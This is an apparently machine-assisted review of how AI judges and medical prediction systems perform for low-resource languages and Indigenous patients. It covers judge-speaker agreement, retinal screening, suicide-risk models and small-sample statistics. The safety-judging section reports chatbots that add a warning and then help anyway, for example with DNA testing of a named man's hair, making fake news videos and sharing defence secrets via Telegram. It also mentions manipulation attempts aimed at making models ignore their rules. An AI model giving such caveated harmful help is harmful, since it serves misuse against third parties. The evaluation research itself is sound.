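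When graders give marks on a scale, researchers often compare the marks using a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, the measure used earlier to compare rankings of models. A rank correlation doesn't measure how strict a grader is, so a judge that marked every answer one point too low could still score a perfect 1.

### Judging the language itself

Bashkir is a Turkic language with about a million speakers, most of them in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had three AI judges and three native speakers score Bashkir texts by six models. On the 100 texts that both groups scored, the rank correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For correctness of the language it was 0.16, too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

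Disagreement among the speakers does not explain these low figures. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that the judges reproduce speakers' ratings for grammar and coherence, but this seems too strong. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so the judges' order accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the speakers' order.

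The judges also ranked some models wrongly. For correctness of the language, they gave 2.66 out of 5 to GPT-2 base, a small model from 2019, and 2.56 to YandexGPT-5-Lite, a much larger Russian one. The speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. A developer who trusted the judges would have chosen the model with clearly worse Bashkir. When the judges compared texts in pairs, nearly half the comparisons ended in a tie.

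All three judges were small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a leading model might do better. But stronger judges have also disagreed with speakers. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) studied Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters, as many Indians type them on their phones. It cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters.

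Four models rewrote English conversations in this form. One native speaker per language then scored a selection of 72 responses, with a maximum score of 12, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same responses. Claude's scores differed from the speakers' by about 4 points on average. It gave one response 10.4 points, while the speaker gave it 3.

Speakers also noticed a difference that barely showed in the similarity scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical average BGE-M3 scores, 0.790 and 0.786, but speakers gave them 10.73 and 9.30 points. The paper calls this a 357-fold underestimate, but that figure means little because it divides a difference on one scale by a difference on another. The speakers also read only selected responses, many chosen because something had gone wrong, while the similarity averages cover all responses.

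Individual responses are better evidence. Qwen3.5 sometimes returned the English text unchanged instead of writing Telugu. The reference was the same English text, so these failures received a perfect similarity score of 1.0, while the model's real attempts at Telugu averaged 0.67.

Sharma and colleagues corrected for this by giving zero to copies, empty responses, endless repetition and text in the wrong script. With that rule, similarity scores ranked the four models in the same order as the speakers did. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have scored about 0.82 in Telugu, slightly above GPT-5.5, instead of 0.63. These checks don't require a speaker, but they find only the failures that someone thought to look for.

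Belay and colleagues had native speakers and GPT-5.2 grade a sample of 100 tutoring answers in ten African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu. The speakers gave higher scores on most criteria, especially teaching quality and language accuracy, with a smaller gap for coherence and naturalness. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 undervalued the answers, but the speakers may also have been lenient. The researchers published no kappa or correlation, so it is hard to tell whether the speakers and GPT-5.2 agreed on which answers were better.

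The judge's scores differed from the speakers' more in Yoruba and Zulu than in some other languages, so a low score in Yoruba could reflect the judge as much as the tutor. The scores may therefore not show which language needs the most work, as they could if the judge were equally strict in every language. The tutor also gave its explanations in English, for English speakers, and answers written entirely in Yoruba might be harder to judge.

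### Judging safety

GPT-5.2 did much better as a judge of safety. Zhang and colleagues had two human evaluators grade 300 answers as safe or unsafe, 30 in each of ten languages. The model's agreement with the two evaluators, measured by kappa, was 0.80 and 0.83. This is the best evidence that an AI judge can work across many languages, including Swahili and Javanese.

But native speakers helped with only three of the languages, Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the rest. A translation can turn a garbled sentence into a clear one, or lose the word that makes an answer dangerous, so the judge and the evaluator may not have been grading quite the same text. Agreement was lower where native speakers took part, with kappa averaging about 0.75 in those three languages and 0.91 in the six translated ones, including perfect agreement in Arabic, Korean and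 Swahili.

With 30 answers per language, this difference in kappa could be due to chance. If three of the 30 answers are unsafe and the judge misses one of them, kappa falls from 1 to 0.78. The perfect score in Swahili also does not show that a Swahili speaker would agree with the judge.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with two other AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 9,450 answers. The three agreed well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.75. This makes it less likely that the grades reflect a quirk of one company's model, but all three could miss the same local insult if none had seen it in training. The choice of judge also affected the results. GPT-4o mini's failure rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude.

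The joint test, whose judge was probably an older model, found more disagreement. Vij and colleagues report how often the judge's labels differed from those of human annotators:

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

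The rates do not follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. They are also hard to compare, because disagreement was greatest on attempts to manipulate a model into ignoring its rules, and the Cantonese test included none. The rates also seem to combine two questions, whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge agreed with people on acceptability 97% of the time, and most of the disagreement was about refusals.

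The AI judge and the human annotator disagreed most often because an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. In Farsi, the judge also accepted some answers that refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sharing such information through Telegram, a messaging app.

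### Why refusals are easier to judge than fluency or offence

An AI grader with a weak grasp of a language can often tell a clear refusal from clear help with a crime by a few words, because the refusal usually contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that" and the help contains instructions. Grading fluency is harder because it requires knowledge of how people write, which a model trained on little text in the language lacks. A model that produces unnatural Bashkir will probably miss unnatural Bashkir in another model's answer.

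Judging correctness requires knowledge of the subject as well as the language. If a chatbot recommends two tablets instead of one, the sentence looks normal, so the judge has to know the right dose and read the number correctly to catch the error. Offence depends on what words and names mean to the people who hear them. In the joint test, the judge accepted an English ballad about Caleb, a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons. A tester who saw only the verdicts would have blamed the chatbot for the difference, though this is one example and the two ballads were not identical.

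An AI judge can miss even a refusal if it doesn't take the expected form. A flat refusal can seem impolite in Farsi, so the models often explained first and declined later, and the judge missed most refusals that did not come at the start. Among the 400 Japanese answers in the kappa example, it recognised only 67 of the 152 that people labelled as refusals. A judge like this would undercount refusals by models that decline politely.

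### Where speakers fall short

Speakers are an imperfect standard too. Sharma and colleagues used one speaker per language, so nobody knows whether a second Kannada speaker would have given similar scores. One person also graded all the Farsi answers in the joint test. That team notes that the test used formal Farsi, although people may well write to chatbots informally, and recommends adding speakers of Dari and Tajik, close relatives of Iranian Farsi. Similarly, a grader from one Shipibo-Konibo village might mark down a phrase that is normal in another.

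People also disagree about what is harmful. Four Korean reviewers often reached different verdicts, and the AI's output sometimes led one of them to reconsider. In another case, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The English annotator found the English answer too vague to help a criminal, while the French annotator found the French one detailed enough. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to the answers themselves, which leaves under 20% that may come from the graders.

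Written instructions make graders more consistent but can force them to give verdicts they disagree with. The Cantonese annotator had to accept an answer that explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure, because it included a warning. In Japan, annotators could see which model had written each answer and what the AI judge had decided. This may have influenced them to agree with the judge more often. If so, the real agreement was lower than the published figures.

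### When a judge is good enough to use

An AI judge needs a separate check for each language and each task. GPT-5.2 had good results judging safety in ten languages but still disagreed with speakers about tutoring. At least two speakers should grade the same sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. How often the speakers agree shows how clear the task is. If they often disagree, the instructions may need more work before anyone can tell whether the judge is right.

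The sample has to include enough bad answers to show how many the judge misses. Testers can then send speakers the uncertain cases, such as answers on which two judges disagree, warnings followed by detailed advice, and replies that mix languages. Vij and colleagues recommend looking for ways to flag borderline cases automatically. Flagging will not find answers that the judge wrongly accepts with no sign of uncertainty, so speakers also need to read a random sample of the answers it has cleared.

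In the Japanese example, people also found every answer the judge rejected unacceptable, so speakers could have concentrated on the 359 it accepted. In a random sample of 100 of these, they would have expected to find about 11 unacceptable answers. Applying that rate to all 359 gives about 40 missed failures. Adding the 41 the judge found gives 81, the number people found by reading every answer. The estimate would vary with the sample, but even a rough correction is better than reporting the judge's count alone, which was about half the true number.

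This saves a lot of work when there are hundreds of thousands of answers. A clinic in the Peruvian Amazon might have only 200, and speakers could have to read most of them just to check a judge in Shipibo-Konibo, so they might as well grade them all. A judge could become useful later, when the developer updates the chatbot and the clinic has to repeat the test, as long as speakers keep checking a sample. The models in earlier tests understood little Shipibo-Konibo, so the clinic should not assume that any judge will pass the first check.

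## Do medical and risk-prediction systems keep their accuracy for Indigenous people?

A system that examines photographs of the eye can fail in a new community even though it doesn't depend on the patient's language, because diseases, equipment and medical records differ from place to place. Tests on Indigenous patients have had mixed results. At an Aboriginal-controlled health service in Perth, Australia, a retinal-screening system detected more diabetic eye disease than a specialist did. In an Apache community in Arizona, one suicide-risk model developed elsewhere worked well, and another was barely better than the screening already in use.

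### What can differ besides language

Disease rates often differ between Indigenous and other populations. Indigenous Australians, for example, have more than five times the rate of diabetes-related vision impairment of other Australians. Even if a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a positive result is more likely to be wrong where the disease is rarer. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, point out that developers have built many diabetes algorithms on public data about the Pima, an Indigenous people of Arizona with a very high rate of diabetes. Some of the resulting papers ignore that rate, so readers could overestimate how well the algorithms would work elsewhere.

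Equipment matters for systems that use images. The Perth clinic took one photograph of each eye, without drops to widen the pupil. Other clinics use drops, take several photographs or have a different camera, so the same system would receive different images.

Medical records can mislead a model because they show the care people received rather than the care they needed. A woman who avoids a hospital that treated her family badly will have a short record, so a model may rate her risk as low. Testing the model on the same records may not expose the error. *Machine learning to predict dementia for American Indian and Alaska native peoples* describes a model that predicted which of 17,398 older patients would receive a dementia diagnosis within two years. If a patient developed dementia but no doctor diagnosed it, a low predicted risk would count as correct.

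Researchers tested two models that predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using data from about seven million visits to seven US health systems. They measured accuracy with AUC, which here is the chance that a model rates a visit followed by a suicide as riskier than one that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. One model was less accurate for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.83 for White patients. The 0.60 figure is uncertain because few of these patients' visits were followed by a suicide, but even the top of its likely range is only 0.69.

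Coley, one of the researchers, told MDedge that such models can perpetuate inequities by treating past care as a reflection of actual needs. But an audit of the suicide-attempt model used at Kaiser Permanente in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

Similar questions arise outside medicine, for example about the prison risk assessments in the court case *Ewert v. Canada* and about facial recognition.

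### A retinal system that worked in Perth

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early detection and treatment prevent most of the resulting vision loss, but almost half of Indigenous Australians with diabetes do not get eye checks as often as national guidelines recommend. A system that grades photographs of the eye for this damage could help where specialists are scarce.

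Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, tested a Google system trained on 2.3 million retinal photographs. The system gives each photograph several scores and uses thresholds to turn them into a grade. The researchers fixed these thresholds before the study began, so they could not adjust them to improve the Perth results.

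The test set contained 1,682 photographs, one per eye, from 864 Aboriginal patients with diabetes. The clinic took them between 2013 and 2020, and the researchers used them in sequence instead of choosing clear or typical cases. Three American retina specialists graded each photograph separately, then reviewed any disagreements in turn until they agreed. The researchers treated the agreed grade as correct. They also compared the system with another specialist, who graded the same photographs alone.

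| Finding | System: sensitivity | Specialist: sensitivity | System: specificity | Specialist: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 98.0% | 87.1% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Sight-threatening retinopathy | 96.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| More than mild retinopathy or an unreadable photograph | 93.7% | 74.4% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

Out of 100 eyes with more than mild disease, the system would miss about two and the specialist about 13. The system would also raise about two more false alarms than the specialist per 100 eyes without such disease. This is usually a good tradeoff for screening, because a missed case can lead to blindness.

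The individual errors are also fairly reassuring. The system missed 8 of 217 eyes with sight-threatening disease, but it still graded 7 of those 8 as needing a referral, though a less urgent one. In ten other eyes, it reported the most advanced stage of retinopathy where the panel had found none, but nine of those eyes had a different problem that needed a referral, such as a blocked vein.

The study's main weakness is that the first row of the table excludes 19% of the photographs because the system, the specialist or the panel could not grade them. The last row is closer to what a clinic would experience, since a clinic cannot leave out a patient whose photograph is blurred. But that row understates how well the specialist found disease, because part of the gap comes from grading photographs that the panel considered unreadable. Even panels of three often disagree about which photographs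 are readable.

The study also took place at a single clinic in a large city, so a remote clinic with a different camera could get different results. It was retrospective: the researchers ran the system on old photographs, and nobody used its grades to treat a patient. They did not systematically check the photographs for other eye diseases, which the system might have missed. They lacked the detailed scans that show swelling at the centre of the retina more reliably than a photograph.

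Within those limits, this is a convincing example of a result that carried over. The study included enough eyes for a fairly precise estimate, and the same system had already done about as well in India and Thailand. Some of the researchers worked for Google, but the locked thresholds and independent grading left little room to favour its product.

### Many more false alarms at a Brazilian hospital

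A retinal algorithm from Brazil had much less consistent results, even though its developers trained and tested it entirely on Brazilian patients. In *Advancing healthcare with artificial intelligence*, dos Reis, Künas and colleagues (2024) trained the algorithm on 70% of 15,816 photographs from a telehealth programme and two specialist centres, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the results at the setting meant for screening.

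| Source of photographs | Share of photographs kept | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide telehealth programme | 19% | 0.98 | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| São Paulo specialist service | 100% | 0.94 | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| Porto Alegre hospital, 2021 | 84% | 0.95 | 95.3% | 72.4% |
| Porto Alegre hospital, 2019 | 69% | 0.92 | 95.3% | 56.7% |

At 92.6% specificity, the algorithm wrongly flags about 7 out of 100 photographs that show no disease needing referral, compared with about 43 at 56.7% specificity. In a remote community where seeing an eye specialist means a long journey, that many false alarms could make a screening programme unworkable.

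Serrao, Lasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for Amazonian health*, cite the drop as evidence that models fail closer to where they were developed than developers assume. They add that nobody has tested the algorithm on data from the Amazon, and they see no reason to expect the decline to stop at 56.7%.

The drop is real, but it isn't clear evidence that the algorithm fails to carry over to new sources, because every source in the table also supplied training photographs. dos Reis and colleagues trained models on each source separately and on all of them together, but they don't make clear which models produced the results for each source. If each source had its own model, the hospital's may have done worse because it learned from fewer photographs. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, since the telehealth programme supplied more than half of all the photographs.

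The selection of photographs may also have made the telehealth result look better. The researchers kept only 19% of that programme's photographs, compared with 69% of the hospital's in 2019. The programme photographed each eye from several angles, which may explain some of the difference, but a clinic could not discard patients in this way.

The nearly identical sensitivities suggest that the researchers chose a separate threshold for each source. In Perth the thresholds were fixed, as they would be for a clinic that bought a finished product. With a fixed threshold, the Brazilian algorithm might have missed more disease at the hospital instead of raising more false alarms.

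The paper does not describe any of these groups as Indigenous, so ethnicity is not an obvious explanation for the gap. Specificity at the Porto Alegre hospital differed by 16 points between 2019 and 2021, although the camera model was the same. A systematic review, *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images in diabetic retinopathy*, found similar variation around the world. All but two of the studies reported a sensitivity of at least 85%, while specificity ranged from 20% to 100%. A health service that checks only sensitivity, the share of disease a system catches, could therefore overlook changes in specificity, which are more likely.

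### Two suicide-risk models in an Apache community

American Indian and Alaska Native people have the highest suicide rate of any racial or ethnic group in the United States. Several health systems use models that search medical records for patients at risk of suicide, so that staff can offer help early. Developers have tested few of these models on Native patients.

Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two suicide risk models at a hospital and clinics of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans. The project was a partnership with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, whose Health Advisory Board and Tribal Council approved it. The researchers applied both models to more than 331,000 past visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska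 Native, and checked which visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days.

One model, from Vanderbilt University, used 713 variables, many of them counts of billing and administrative codes. The other came from the Mental Health Research Network (MHRN), a group of US health systems. Its developers chose far fewer variables, such as depression, drug use and earlier suicide attempts, because of their known links to suicide. The researchers compared both models with existing screening, which they defined broadly to include questionnaires, recent suicidal thoughts and any recorded past attempt.

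| Measure | Existing screening | Vanderbilt model | MHRN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for an attempt within 90 days | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Visits to follow up for each one that preceded an attempt, at equal sensitivity | 39 | 172 | 50 |

The researchers expected neither model to keep its performance, but the MHRN model did well. The 10% of visits it rated riskiest included 51% of all visits that were followed by a suicide attempt. The Vanderbilt model's riskiest 10% included 20% of them, compared with the 10% expected from choosing visits at random.

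The second row of the table is less favourable to the MHRN model. If staff set the model to catch as many cases as existing screening does (about 37%), they would have to follow up slightly more visits per true case. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to catch more cases, which they cannot do with a yes-or-no screening result. Catching 70% of cases would take 123 follow-ups per true case.

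To find out why the models differed, Haroz and colleagues shuffled each piece of information among the visits and measured how much the AUC fell. In the Vanderbilt model, body mass index ranked third in importance in Vanderbilt's own data but 810th in the Apache data, and age fell from first to twelfth. A diagnosis of depression was the MHRN model's most important item in both places. The researchers suspect that the Vanderbilt model relied too much on administrative counts, which depend on how each hospital works and keeps its records.

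The MHRN model has also carried over to Alaska. *Validating a predictive algorithm for suicide risk with Alaska Native populations* (Shaw, Beans and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 10,864 patients of an Alaska Native-owned health system, all with a behavioural health diagnosis. The AUC was 0.83, and the top 5% of visits by predicted risk accounted for 40% of suicide attempts. The two studies covered very different places, but neither tested the model on the hundreds of other tribes in the United States.

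### What local data added

Both outside models ranked patients at least slightly better than chance, but their predicted risks were wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk for one group of patients and a 2% risk for another, when the true rates are 1% and 0.5%. It ranks the groups correctly, so its AUC may be high, but it overstates both risks fourfold. A clinic using the model to call everyone with a risk above 3% would call far more people than intended.

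Haroz and colleagues corrected this by recalibrating the models, which means adjusting the predicted risks to match the rates observed at the site. After that, neither model showed a detectable mismatch. But recalibration does not fix a poor ranking, so the Vanderbilt model would still often have ranked the wrong people as highest risk.

The same research group then trained a new model on the Indian Health Service's own records. Its AUC was 0.83, slightly above the outside MHRN model's 0.81 but well within the uncertainty of the MHRN estimate. Local data therefore mattered most for correcting the predicted risks and showing which outside model to trust, since building a new model did little to improve the ranking of patients by risk. NIMH's *Predictive Models Show Promise in Preventing Suicide* reports that the new models correctly identified people at risk 82% of the time, but this seems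 to confuse AUC with sensitivity, which depends on the risk threshold staff choose.

*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model with a short screening questionnaire that staff had used at 26,896 emergency visits. The questionnaire identified 17.8% of the visits that were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. The model identified 42.9% when it flagged roughly the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, and 78.2% when it flagged roughly the top quarter. Only about 1 in 80 visits in that larger group was followed by an attempt or death.

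Staff still have reason to use the questionnaire despite its low figure, because the model relies on past records, including earlier answers to the same questionnaire, and new patients have few of these. The researchers recommend using the model as a safety net for patients whom the questionnaire misses or whom nobody screens. Staff had recorded no questionnaire result at 37% of emergency visits. Although the questionnaire is the established tool, nobody has validated it for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so it had less local evidence behind it than the AI model.

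Local data can also include information that no hospital has. The White Mountain Apache Tribe runs its own suicide surveillance programme, which supplied the death records for these studies. In *Reaching those at highest risk for suicide*, Haroz, Walsh and colleagues had earlier used the programme's data on 2,390 people to predict later attempts. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the statistical method, compared with 0.57 when a past attempt was the only predictor.

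Medical records rarely include some of the things that protect people. In *A Guide to Constructing Indigenous Statistical Spaces for Prevention Science Research*, Quiroz de la Sierra (2026) names cultural identity, ties between generations and traditional healing, and argues that models without them can misjudge risk even when their statistical accuracy is high. The Apache and Alaska results show that a model can rank patients well without this information, but no one has tested whether adding it would help.

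Training on Indigenous people's data does not guarantee a useful model either. Rogers and colleagues trained three kinds of model on data from 2,468 American Indian participants in a long-running heart study. About 4% had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. One model classified everyone as healthy, so it was 96% accurate but found none of the cases. They attribute the low sensitivity largely to false alarms, but this model produced none.

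Accuracy is also only a step towards preventing suicides. Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, worked with nine Native American case managers and supervisors to decide how staff should see and act on a risk score. A trial at three Indian Health Service clinics is testing whether an algorithm combined with brief supportive contacts reduces suicide. BiotechHunter's listing for the trial, *Native-RISE (Risk Identification for Suicide and Enhanced Care)*, gives 1,687 participants and a planned end date of September 2028 for collecting data on the main outcome. Clinicians in the comparison group also receive a risk notification, so the trial may reveal more about the contacts than about the algorithm.

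### The same illness in different words

With chatbots, language again becomes a factor in medical prediction, even for patients who speak a country's main language. At a meeting in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, in July 2026, teams of participants wrote roughly ten clinical cases and gave each one to widely used chatbots in two versions. The first used standard medical terms, and the second gave the same clinical facts in expressions that an Amazonian patient might use.

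Serrao and colleagues report that the answers to the second version differed in tone and technical depth. The chatbots also based some conclusions about the patient's condition on how the patient spoke instead of the facts of the case. A patient could therefore get the wrong advice even if the chatbot interpreted every word correctly.

This illustrates a possible problem but does not measure it. Serrao and colleagues do not report how many diagnoses changed or how many became worse. Even if they did, ten cases would be too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If three diagnoses had changed, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The participants also wrote the cases themselves, perhaps with this problem in mind, and chatbots can give different answers when asked the same question again.

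The second version was also both Amazonian and non-medical, so either difference could have changed the answers. A patient from São Paulo who described her symptoms in everyday words might have received the same answers. A third version, in everyday Portuguese from elsewhere in Brazil, would help separate the two effects. Some of the changed answers may have been improvements, since a patient who uses everyday words may prefer a less technical answer.

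Stronger evidence that dialect can affect a model's decisions comes from outside medicine. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning the writers' race. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

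Those models are now old, and the study did not involve medical advice or Indigenous people. It still makes the Manaus observation more plausible, and health researchers could copy its method. They could write a few hundred cases in matched versions, run each several times, and ask clinicians to grade the advice without seeing which version produced it.

### Why some systems carried over

The Perth system and the MHRN model both relied on signs closely connected to the outcome. Damaged blood vessels are part of retinopathy, and depression and past attempts are known risk factors for suicide in many populations. The Vanderbilt model depended more on how often patients visited a hospital and how staff coded those visits, which can differ between health systems even when the patients do not.

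The amount and variety of training data probably mattered too. The Perth system was trained on 2.3 million photographs, while the Brazilian researchers trained theirs on about 11,000. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, since the Vanderbilt model used much more information about each patient than the MHRN model and did worse.

The health system where patients get care may be just as important. The MHRN model did well in Apache and Alaska Native health services, but similar models did poorly for Native patients in seven mainstream health systems. On a reservation with few other places to seek care, one set of records may cover most of a patient's medical history. Native patients elsewhere may divide their care between a tribal clinic and a private hospital, so neither has a complete record. No study has tested this explanation, and the mainstream result is based on very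 few deaths.

These explanations come from a few studies that differ in many ways, so they are more useful for choosing what to check than for predicting results. For example, a clinic considering the Perth system could start by checking its camera and the share of photographs that are unreadable. A clinic considering a suicide-risk model could check which parts of the record the model uses and whether the clinic's own staff record them the same way.

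### What manufacturers disclose about the patients they tested

A health service can also rarely find out from public documents whether a manufacturer tested a product on patients like those the service treats. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. The public summaries for 660 of them (95.5%) did not report demographic representation.

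Reporting may have improved since then, but not in a way that helps Indigenous patients much. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a review of 168 devices from 2024, found that 26 summaries (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. The review grouped patients as White, Black, Asian or Other, so its figures cannot show how many of the 26 devices were tested on Indigenous people. A summary that listed Indigenous patients would also need to report the device's accuracy for them separately, because a small group barely affects the overall average.

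Evidence that medical AI benefits patients is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. Serrao and colleagues know of no comparable audit for Brazil. A clinic in the Amazon would therefore have to ask the manufacturer for results on patients like its own and, if there were none, run its own test of the device.

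## How much evidence can a small community provide?

A clinic that has to run its own test may serve only a few hundred people. That is enough to show whether a system fails often, but usually not enough to rule out rare failures. Results from other groups can help if the community resembles them in the ways that affect how the system performs, but checking the resemblance also requires local data.

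### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose Shipibo-Konibo speakers ask a chatbot 100 health questions and find no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%, because at that rate roughly one such test in 20 would find none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The highest rate that remains plausible, called the 95% upper bound, depends only on the number of independent trials, n:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

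| Trials with no harmful answer | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and it answers 50 questions a week, it would give about 26 harmful answers a year. To show that the rate is no higher than 1%, testers would need 299 trials with no harmful answers, or 473 with one.

The usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small tests like these. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that when a system never fails, the error bar has zero width, as if the result were certain. For a system that gets 18 of 20 questions right, the formula gives a range of 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, gives 70% to 97%.

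Some published tests are very small. The 101-language grammar benchmark used in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* has 26 items in one language and 4,166 in another. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for the smaller set and 1.4 for the larger, but both count equally in an average across languages. When the researchers dropped the smallest sets, their estimate of how much grammatical ability one model lost in chatbot training rose from 33.0% to 43.1%.

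A community that cannot ask thousands of questions can choose questions that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an invented example of a skilled tester who can make an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If this tester tries once and does not make the model fail, the result is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that draw harm from the unsafe model only once in 1,000 tries. A method that works equally well on safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish them. Health workers who know what remedies their patients combine could write good questions of this kind, but the results would not show how often ordinary patients get harmful answers.

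### Why a thousand prompts can count as fewer than sixty

These bounds assume that the trials are independent. Prompts from one person share a dialect, a spelling and a set of concerns, so a chatbot that fails on one of them is more likely to fail on the others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the standard correction from survey research:

effective sample size = total prompts / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

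Here m is the number of prompts per speaker, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for the same speaker. The table uses a ρ of 0.05, which is fairly low.

| Speakers | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 333 | 1,000 | 57 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 273 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 |

With this correlation, three speakers could provide the equivalent of at most 60 independent prompts, however many they wrote. If the chatbot gave no harmful answers to their thousand prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, rather than the 0.3% that a thousand independent prompts would imply. Three speakers are also far too few to estimate ρ. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups (here, speakers) as the usual minimum for a common method of correcting error bars, so recruiting more speakers is safer than relying on a correction.

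The effect is large in real tests. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems each translated into ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this repetition raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The 2,500 questions therefore provided about as much evidence as 700 independent ones.

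Speech recognition results can depend heavily on who is speaking. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, tested recognisers on one speaker at a time after training them on the others. In Fongbe, a language of Benin, the word error rate was nearly 55 points higher for the hardest speaker than for the easiest. In Iban, spoken on Borneo, the difference was nearly 13 points. Randomly mixing everyone's recordings gave about the same average error rate with much less variation. Random mixes are therefore useful for comparing recognisers, but a clinic also needs to know the error rate for the patients whose speech is hardest to recognise.

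### How many patients a medical test needs

Chia and colleagues calculated in advance how many eyes they needed for the Perth study. They expected the system to detect 95% of sight-threatening disease and wanted to show that the true figure was at least 90%. A standard formula reproduces their answer:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 183

The 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of passing a system whose true sensitivity is only 90%. The 0.842 gives a system with a true sensitivity of 95% an 80% chance of passing. All 183 eyes must have the disease, so the study needed many more:

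- The researchers expected 15% of readable eyes to have the disease, which requires 183 / 0.15 = 1,220 readable eyes.
- They expected 15% of photographs to be unreadable, which requires 1,220 / 0.85 ≈ 1,435 eyes, close to the 1,440 they planned for.

A community with 300 diabetic patients would have 600 eyes to test. At the same rates, about 76 of them would be readable and diseased. If the system detected the disease in 72 of those, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 87% to 98%. Even after testing every diabetic patient, the community could not show that the system met the 90% minimum.

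The Perth analysis also treated each eye as independent, although most patients contributed two. If results for a patient's two eyes had a correlation of 0.5, the study's 1,682 eyes from 864 patients would provide about as much evidence as 1,140 independent eyes. The published margins of error are therefore probably a little too narrow, but the system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease would still be clearly above 90%.

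### When most positive results are wrong

The chance that a patient's positive result is correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. The table applies the Perth system's accuracy for more-than-mild retinopathy (98.0% sensitivity and 95.1% specificity) to 1,000 eyes in two populations.

| | 20% of eyes diseased | 2% of eyes diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes flagged | 196 | 20 |
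| Healthy eyes flagged | 39 | 48 |
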